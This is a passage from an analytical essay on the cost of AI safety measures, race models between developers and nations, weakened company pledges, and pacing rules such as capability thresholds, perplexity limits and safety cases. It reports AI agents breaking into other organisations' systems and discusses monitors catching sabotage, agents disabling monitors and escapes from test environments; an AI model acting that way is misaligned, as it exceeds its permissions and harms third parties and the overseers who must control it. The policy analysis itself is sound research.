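Companies have the opposite incentive when they address investors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to less constrained competitors, but companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down how much the company would give up for safety. The revenue and computing figures are more reliable than either kind of statement, because investors can sue if the figures are false.

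How much a delay matters depends on the size of the company's lead. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead if rivals kept going. But starting training six weeks late need not delay the release by six weeks, since the company may make up some of the time in later stages.

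### When safety work pays for itself

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay. One day's trading is poor evidence because other news also moves prices, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

Reliability is the most direct commercial benefit of safety measures. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At that share, third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion included an average of about $840 million from each of them. An agent that deleted such a customer's records could easily cost its developer more than the monitoring that would have stopped it.

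There is less evidence that customers choose a developer for its safety record. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face at the start of the third quarter of 2026, yet Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter. He points to the quality of the models, including users' dislike of several Claude versions. The comparison is not clean, because Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own systems had hacked three organisations. Still, any safety advantage Anthropic had was not enough to offset its models' weaker performance.

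Avoiding incidents also saves money, but a company that counts only its own losses will undervalue preventing the largest ones. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that the damage from a catastrophe could be too great to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. A measure that lowered the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10 billion a year to society. Shareholders of a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so the measure would be worth at most $1 billion a year to them. If it cost $3 billion a year, it would be worthwhile for society but not for the shareholders.

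Anthropic's directors have some legal freedom to choose safety measures that reduce profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and a stated public purpose. This duty doesn't specify how much profit to give up.

Companies may notice the benefit to recruitment soonest. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since a few senior researchers can be worth more to a developer than a small saving in compute. But this is his own account, and he has not published a survey of recruits or of the people who went elsewhere.

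### How the cost may change as capability rises

All these measurements concern today's models. In 2024 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt asked how the "safety tax" might change later. He uses the term to mean how much a developer must invest in safety, relative to capability, for the technology to stay safe. A developer can invest less than this required amount.

Cotton-Barratt is concerned with threats to humanity's survival. He expects the tax to be low for systems about as capable as people, because they would struggle to build an independent base of power and the companies running them could watch for attempts. He expects it to rise as systems become mildly or moderately superintelligent and have more ways to cause a catastrophe, then fall again for very strong superintelligence. By then, researchers and AI systems would have had much more practice at alignment and might know how to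 build a mind that needs little supervision.

The safety tax also rises if AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, which Cotton-Barratt thinks is most likely in the middle period. AI tools might also make it easier for companies and governments to agree to accept a high tax, if the tools arrive before the tax peaks.

In an invented example, staying safe requires $5 of safety spending for every $100 of capability spending today, $60 during the middle period and $15 at the end. A developer that always spends $20 per $100 is safe at the start and end but $40 short in the middle period. It could not have predicted that shortfall from today's cost alone, even if it had measured that cost perfectly.

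Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in this picture. Whether the safety tax starts low depends on companies being able to spot a system working against them, and models have become harder to monitor since he wrote. Whether it falls at the end depends on surviving the middle period with methods that still work on stronger systems. If each new kind of model needs new methods, the tax might stay high.

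### Two per cent of compute or six weeks

A developer choosing between a permanent monitor and a delay has to compare a yearly cost with a one-time cost. A hypothetical company has steady revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter, as Anthropic had in the third quarter, or $67.2 billion a year. It spends 55% of revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the first half, and each extra dollar of sales costs 40 cents to serve. The company can either run a monitor that permanently uses 2% of its compute or delay by six weeks a new model that would raise revenue by a fifth.

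Compute costs about $37 billion a year, and the monitor costs about 2% of that, or $740 million a year. Six weeks of revenue is $7.75 billion. Losing a fifth of that means losing $1.55 billion in revenue, or about $930 million in profit after subtracting the cost of serving customers.

| Measure | Cost in the first year | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor using 2% of compute | $0.74 billion | $2.2 billion |
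| One six-week delay | $0.93 billion | $0.93 billion |
| One six-week delay, with 5% of existing revenue lost to rivals for a year | $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion |
| A six-week delay for each of two models a year | $1.9 billion | $5.6 billion |

In the first year, one delay costs more than the monitor if the new model would have raised revenue by more than about 16%. Over three years, the monitor costs more than twice as much as a single delay, unless the delay drives customers away. If revenue and compute doubled every year, the monitor's three-year cost would rise to about $5.2 billion. The assumption about lost customers matters most and is the hardest to check in advance.

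In Gan's model, cutting the compute for capability research by 2% lengthens the 18-month takeoff period by three or four days. Stopping that research for six weeks at the start lengthens it by only about 17 days, because the company resumes with more chips. Delaying only the release by six weeks doesn't lengthen it at all. The company loses the same $930 million, and testers get six more weeks with the finished model while work on its successor continues at full speed.

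## Holding to the balance when competitors do not

A delay hurts a developer most when its rivals keep going. As 80,000 Hours explains, every week a company holds back gives the others a chance to win its customers, investors and researchers. So each developer may cut its own safety work even if all of them want a slower and safer industry. Economists and philosophers have modelled this problem in several ways, and their results depend heavily on the models' assumptions.

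### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum m, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, so the other teams' precautions don't reduce it.

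A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures hostility between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all n teams choose safety level s and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/m, where m measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. Winning instead of a rival is worth e × s to that team, where e measures hostility between teams. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds d to the chance of disaster. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = m/(n × e), so the teams settle on that level, or on 1 if the formula gives more. Safety therefore falls with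 more teams or more hostility, and rises when capability matters more.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose. With full hostility, the runner-up would give up all its safety to win, so a leader that is 0.1 ahead can choose a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. With less hostility, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the level of hostility. A team that knows only its own capability c chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e(n − 1)). The table shows the average chance of disaster from these formulas when m is 1.

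| Teams | Hostility | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

*Racing to the precipice* says in its abstract that, surprisingly, information increases the risk. Teams are safest in every row when they know no one's capability, including their own. But at the lower level of hostility, teams that know everyone's capability take less risk on average than teams that know only their own, because a leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful without losing the race.

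These results depend on a race in which each team decides only once and only the winner gets a prize. A team cannot see a rival slow down and respond by slowing down too, and a losing team gains nothing except the benefit of someone else's safe AI. Real developers make new decisions every few months, and several of them earn billions at the same time.

### Why a company might join a race it expects to lose by

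*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. If more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Once there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

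Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race. In an invented example, two firms race for a prize worth 100, with a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 400. If there is no catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning the prize, so a firm that races expects 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 400, or −85. If it drops out and its rival carries on with the same risk, it expects −120. Both would be better off if neither raced, since each would then get 0.

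Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses "suicide region" for the conditions under which competitors race despite the risk of a shared catastrophe. In his model, the loss from that catastrophe appears on both sides of the decision and cancels out, so a worse catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, and neither do smaller disasters along the way. He contrasts his model with a 2025 one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the gain from moving first. They model a choice made before the race begins, while Tan assumes that the race has already started and that second place is worth almost nothing.

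The cancellation also requires that one firm's withdrawal hardly changes the danger. If dropping out reduced the risk in the example from 30% to 20%, the firm would expect −80 from dropping out and −85 from staying in, so it would rather drop out. A leading developer may well have that much influence, especially if others copy its work.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can also gain by convincingly committing to more safety, because its competitors should respond by slowing down. In their model, companies have a selfish reason to support regulation, since a common rule relieves the pressure to cut safety. This is a different motive from the one large companies are accused of, which is wanting rules that shut out small ones, although a company could have both. Limiting resources doesn't always help, because when there are only a few firms, giving them more can reduce the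 risk by letting them pursue both speed and safety.

### When rivals can watch and respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A safe level of capability rises at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If either firm goes above that level, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that ends their profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

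In an example with invented numbers, a year at full speed multiplies a firm's own profits by about 2.7 and cuts its rival's by about 40%. The safe level rises at half of full speed, and exceeding it carries the same risk no matter by how much. If that risk is below about 22% a year, the firms cannot keep to the safe level, because either would gain by racing. Above about 39%, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leading firm does better by slowing down for a while. Between 22% and 39%, the firms may settle into either racing or keeping to the safe level. Both would prefer that both keep to it, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone if it expects the other to race regardless.

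Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. If the safe level rose at 80% of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to about 10% and 18%, because a firm that stayed at the safe level would give up less progress. A developer that invests in safety research may therefore reduce the pressure to race as well as the danger from its own models. Fudenberg and Koh don't model that investment, though, and assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do.

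They also study what happens when rivals see a model only after its release. A firm can then race in secret and keep the lead it has built by the time its rival reacts. With the numbers above, a 26% yearly risk, and firms that value a pound of next year's profit at 55p today, pacing breaks down if the delay between development and release exceeds about seven months. If they value that pound at only 37p, the limit is about three and a half months. If the risk is high enough, pacing can hold however long the delay is.

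Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from revealing their internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators. Armstrong and colleagues found information dangerous, but the teams in their model could only use it to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to catch a rival that breaks the pattern and to race in response. Information about rivals is therefore more useful when it comes with a way to respond.

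An earlier model by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), has a less hopeful result. In that model, a firm that stops cannot start again. If firms also monitor each other poorly and the risk is high, each waits for the other to stop first. Both models have only two firms, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* the firms, unlike real developers, know exactly where the safe level is.

### Separating the pressures to race

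In November, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) added rivals to Gan's model of a single developer. Three labs each choose how much compute to put into capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. The full-speed case is unchanged, at 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe.

Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. He measures this in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risk rates. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, chosen to maximise the labs' joint value, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A racing lab requires about 8.3 points, which Gan divides into three parts:

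- Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, because labs prefer to be paid sooner.
- The shared hazard adds 0.5 points. Each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, so it requires three times the reduction.
- The contest for commercial leadership adds 7.5 points. In the model, a lab with a year's lead over two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the main prize, instead of a third.

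| Situation | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% and the others respond | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| All labs race with a 25% safety share | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Arriving early does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

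One lab's restraint achieves only 27% of what the common rule would. Raising every lab's safety share to 25% achieves somewhat more, but the labs cancel part of the benefit by racing harder. A developer or regulator that increases safety work without limiting speed should therefore expect less than the full improvement.

The contest looks by far the most important of the three pressures, but Gan did not measure it. He assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that the model produced this result, so the 7.5 points are the amount needed to explain the assumed behaviour. The contest's effect on risk also depends on when in the calculation it is removed. Removing it first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the shared hazard closes only 39%. If the starting risk is 25%, these figures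 fall to 69% and 20%.

Like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan finds that more labs make the race more dangerous, but for a different reason. His new labs bring their own compute instead of taking part of a fixed pool. The risk rises from 53% with two labs to 81% with four. He also finds that labs would slow to the common-rule pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. But real publication is late and incomplete, and it also reaches foreign rivals. The model leaves out those rivals and any revenue earned during the race, and its labs cannot change their research shares once they have chosen them.

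### Safety pledges that companies weakened or dropped

In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute for aligning superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team that was to use it, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after making the pledge, which it never fulfilled (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). The episode fits the race models, but it doesn't prove that rivals were the cause. Product teams inside OpenAI wanted the same chips, and no outsider could check how the company was counting them.

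In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it follows for handling dangerous capabilities. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. It also said the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

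One can defend such a clause with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the threat to race in response helps deter both firms from racing. But the threat works only if rivals know what will trigger it and would lose by triggering it. A competitor that already releases models without safeguards may not care if OpenAI weakens its own, in which case the clause gives OpenAI more freedom without making anyone else more careful.

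Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic can argue that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint lowers the risk from 75% to 57%. Most of the risk remains, which supports part of this argument, but the reduction counts against the new policy.

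A pledge that binds a company only while it has a lead offers the least protection when competition is closest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and also took their opponent's earlier behaviour into account. Executives have far more at stake than the participants did, and they work with boards and lawyers, so the experiment makes a similar tendency in AI companies plausible but doesn't show how strong it would be.

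### What the delays of 2026 add

The companies later acted more cautiously than their weakened promises might suggest. OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release, and Anthropic postponed its next training run, though no law required this. The Hugging Face attack helped change both companies' plans, so Tan's prediction that smaller disasters would not slow the race looks too strong.

However, the 2026 delays are a limited test of the race models. Both companies had discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and each could expect another such incident to bring lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. They had less self-interest in reducing a danger that everyone would share. The delays also lasted only weeks or months, so the companies could keep racing afterwards. If a company held back its strongest model for a year while a rival took its customers,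 that would be much stronger evidence against the race models.

Holding back may also become a greater disadvantage as AI does more of the research. 80,000 Hours reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. If a rival's AI could do all its research, the rival might make several months of progress at today's pace while another company paused for one month, and the gap could keep growing. This is a reason for companies to agree on restraint before research is fully automated, while they have less to lose from it.

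### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic calls its answer to competitive pressure a "race to the top". It builds frontier models while showing that responsible practices are possible, and relies on recruits, customers and the press to make its rivals adopt them. As Mowshowitz stresses, the phrase doesn't mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Some practices have spread in this way. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with a framework that December, and Google DeepMind with another in May 2024. In 2026 OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Anthropic's example may not have been the cause, since governments and researchers were asking for similar measures. Companies also seem more willing to adopt a practice than to carry it out in full. Mowshowitz complains that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its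 evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because of trade secrets.

The same mechanism can spread weaker standards. If a company known for its caution drops a promise to pause, others can more easily defend having no such promise.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic pushes its competitors to build faster by building stronger models, and that the safety practices it spreads are far too weak to make up for this. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place. A supporter could answer that the most sought-after researchers and customers want the best models, so a company well behind the frontier would have less influence. No one has measured how much of Anthropic's influence comes from its position and how much from its practices.

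Amodei doesn't claim the strategy is enough. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". In Gan's terms, a race to the top can raise every lab's safety share but leaves the reward for arriving first unchanged.

### The argument that a slowdown helps China

Governments face a similar problem, with national security at stake as well as profit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out the case for it in four claims: someone can build AGI soon; whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate every other country; it matters greatly which country that is, since an authoritarian state might use AGI to entrench its rule worldwide; and a rival is racing or soon will be.

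If all four are true, slowing down looks reckless. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress in 2024 to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Amodei, who wants to pace development, still opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States has room for reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China, such as limiting its access to chips.

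Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racers' view with a set of payoffs in which only the order of the numbers matters. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, even though both countries would prefer mutual restraint to both racing.

These payoffs leave out the risk of catastrophe, and including it can change the answer. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger. The table uses invented estimates and treats a catastrophe as worth −10 to both countries. Each row gives the risk if neither country races, if one races, and if both race.

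| Risk of catastrophe | Both hold back | Only we race | Only they race | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1%, 2%, 4% | 2.9 | 3.7 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| 5%, 20%, 40% | 2.4 | 1.2 | −2.0 | −2.8 |

Each country should still race at the lower risks, but at the higher ones each should hold back even if the other races, because joining in would double an already serious danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium, using a model in which governments choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. People who accept the same strategic logic can therefore disagree about whether to race if they disagree about how much racing adds to the risk.

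The truth of the fourth claim can also change, since a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. A defender of racing could reply that a government cannot safely wait for proof of its rival's plans.

### How large the American lead is

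In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow its research without losing its lead because its main advantage is in compute. He estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, a lead of several years, but is only a few months ahead in research.

A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Extra compute speeds up research less than proportionally, so Parrack estimates that the American lab does research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. This is close to the result from Gan's models, in which research speed grows with the square root of compute. If the Chinese lab had 100 chips and the American lab had 350, the American lab could match the Chinese lab's pace with about 100. It could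 use 200 for research and still be around 40% faster, with 150 left for safety, security and customers.

Compute also determines how many AI systems a country can run. With models of equal quality, the United States could run nine times as many as China, for the economy or for defence. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States only matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for running models (8.5 times China's total compute, compared with 0.5 for China).

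Parrack adds that racing may save less time than people expect. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A lead is also worth little if China can steal a model's weights, copy its algorithms or train Chinese models on its answers. A slower pace would give American labs time to improve their security.

A critic can accept these numbers and still doubt the conclusion. Nine thousand AI systems might lose to a thousand better ones if the better ones can break into the computers that the nine thousand run on. The nine-to-one ratio could also shrink if China smuggles chips or makes more of its own, and more efficient methods could make chips matter less. 80,000 Hours cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model rivalled the best American ones in early 2025 although it reportedly used a fraction of the computing power.

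The estimated research speeds are also hard to reconcile with a lead of only a few months. If American labs did independent research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should grow by nearly six months every year. The difference in compute may be recent, or Chinese labs may keep up by learning from American work. If Chinese labs mostly copy, an American slowdown would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. If they mostly make their own discoveries, American labs could slow by almost half before the lead began to shrink.

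### Whether racing weakens safety research

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race leaves the world less time to solve alignment and takes people and money away from safety research. A race would also make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research. Officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that racing makes technical safety research less likely to succeed.

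Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need stronger models to work with. But this doesn't answer the concern about cooperation, because rivals have reasons to keep results secret, even results they could all use. It also doesn't show that safety research would keep up with capability.

The record so far is mixed. OpenAI's clause openly allows the company to lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release, but Anthropic moved senior staff into safety work during intense competition. Researchers could test whether competition weakens safety by comparing releases that closely followed a rival's with those that did not. If it does, the first group should have had less time for testing, a smaller share of resources devoted to safety in the preceding months, and more faults discovered afterwards.

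China's response to the American delays of 2026 could help show whether its labs mainly copy American work or race independently. If they mainly copy, their progress should have slowed some months later. If they race independently, they should have closed part of the gap, and this would show in their training runs, chip purchases and results on new tests. Better security at American labs would also help distinguish the two, because it should hurt a copier much more than an independent rival.

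Governments could also test how much a small lead in capability is worth. On a sealed network, they could have nine copies of last year's model defend against one copy of this year's, then vary the numbers and tasks. If the older models usually defended successfully, the American advantage in compute would be a good reason to accept slower research. If the newer model usually won, even a lead of a few months would be much harder to give up.

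## Tying the pace of development to evidence of safety

A developer that can slow down still has to decide when. If it waits until a model is finished to decide, it will already have paid for the training, and customers will be expecting a release. It can instead adopt a rule in advance that allows development to continue only once a stated condition is met.

| Rule | What makes the developer wait | Who judges |
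|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A test finds a dangerous ability before the safeguards are ready | Usually the developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Safety case | Reviewers reject the argument that the model is safe enough | Outside auditors or a regulator |
| Waiting period | The developer finishes a much stronger model | Whoever decides which models count as much stronger |
| Cap on research compute | Capability research reaches its permitted share of the chips | An auditor with access to computing records |
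| Ceiling on monthly risk | The estimated chance of catastrophe in a month exceeds a limit | Forecasters or a regulator |
| Full pause | An event or a date named in advance | The company or governments that declare the pause |

### What people proposed in 2026

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 signed it, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask their employers to slow down immediately.

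People have since used the word "pacing" for quite different policies. The AI Futures Project takes it to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability appears. IFP would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. Once research passed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or products. Under this plan, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) warns that while the term stays vague, opponents will attack plans that nobody holds and supporters will promise benefits that no real mechanism would bring.

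In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

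His November essay proposed five principles for legislation, summarised in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026):

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and authorities could block dangerous ones.
- Embedded evaluators would check the company's safeguards.
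- A much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before helping to improve its successors.
- Models at set levels of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security.

OpenAI's November proposals concentrate on capability thresholds, and the AI Futures Project prefers limits on research compute and an international pause.

### Capability thresholds

Many company safety policies contain what the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls if-then commitments. If a model has a certain ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure customers couldn't easily get that help. People who disagree about when a model will gain this ability can still agree on what should happen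 then.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement. Models with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, need adequate safeguards before deployment. Models with "Critical" capability, which could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, also need safeguards during development. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents can do harm before release.

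A developer can stay below a threshold by testing its model with few attempts or weak tools. If a model completes a difficult laboratory-planning task in 3% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but a criminal who tries 100 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success. Outside testers can detect inadequate testing by repeating the developer's tests with more attempts and better tools.

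A developer can also change a commitment before it applies. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept the promise. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old scheme and that its current policy included capability thresholds for the fourth level, but that policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised. Comparing successive versions of a policy reveals such changes, which deserve the most suspicion when the company already has test results for the affected model.

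### Perplexity as a common yardstick

A threshold for biological weapons does not cover dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a more general measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training.

Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next, so a lower score means better prediction. If those probabilities were 50%, 25% and 80% for three tokens, their negative natural logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. Raising the second probability to 50% would lower the average to 0.54.

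Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on the company's own code. The percentages in the table are geometric averages, and assume that he used natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with this score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of written reasoning |
| 0.76 (a recent model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
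| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | about 50% | Further major abilities, as yet unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He thinks AI could rapidly produce many improvements in pre-training as soon as 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up.

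On 30 November Altman and Brockman adopted the idea as OpenAI policy, with monitorability as the main condition for passing the first threshold. But Pachocki had not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also had not specified the milestone, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Constantin adds that Altman and Brockman did not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

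The most serious objection is that perplexity measures only part of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they were almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without improving its perplexity.

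The scores are also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total negative logarithm of 760. If one company's software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 800, the models score 0.76 and 0.95 per token. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve that problem, but companies also train on different mixtures of text, and a model trained mostly on code will look better on a test made of code.

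Another difficulty is that no model can predict text perfectly, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that minimum. If so, evenly spaced limits on perplexity would allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

A limit also gives companies a reason to score badly, when they would usually want to score well. A company close to the limit could leave text resembling the test out of its training data, or improve the model in ways that perplexity doesn't measure. An outside evaluator could guard against this by testing models on several secret collections of text and looking for any that do much better at real tasks than their scores predict. Perplexity is more useful as an early warning of new abilities than as the only limit.

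### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones. For example, the claim that an AI agent will not sabotage the company's research might rest on the claims that the monitor catches sabotage, the agent can't disable the monitor, and staff can undo any damage in time. If the case depends on five independent claims that are each 98% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 90%. A reviewer therefore has reason to focus on the weakest claim, even if the others are strong.

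In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) describes how a safety case could control the pace of development. Before deploying a model, a company would have to convince outside auditors that it was safe. If the company failed, it would halt development until it had dealt with the auditors' concerns. This puts the burden of proof on the company and lets auditors raise dangers for which no one had set a threshold.

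Westover thinks the method would fail at present, because nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, and auditors would face heavy pressure to approve. He also thinks the halt would come too late. A driver heading for a cliff should not plan to brake at the edge, even if they know exactly where it is, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Halting deployment also does not stop anyone from stealing the company's research methods.

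Amodei's proposal partly answers the last two objections, since it would let authorities block training and internal use as well as release. It does not improve the evidence. Lifland, who works with Westover, still wants the government to have this power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

Companies can also write documents to satisfy an auditor and base their real decisions on something else. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with a California law while keeping its own scaling policy. An auditor should ask which document staff follow, although having two is not evidence of deceit. Outsiders can test auditors by giving them a safety case with a serious planted flaw. They can test a company by comparing the predictions in its own safety case with later events. If the company predicted one escape from a test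 environment a year and there were six, its next safety case needs much better evidence.

### Waiting periods

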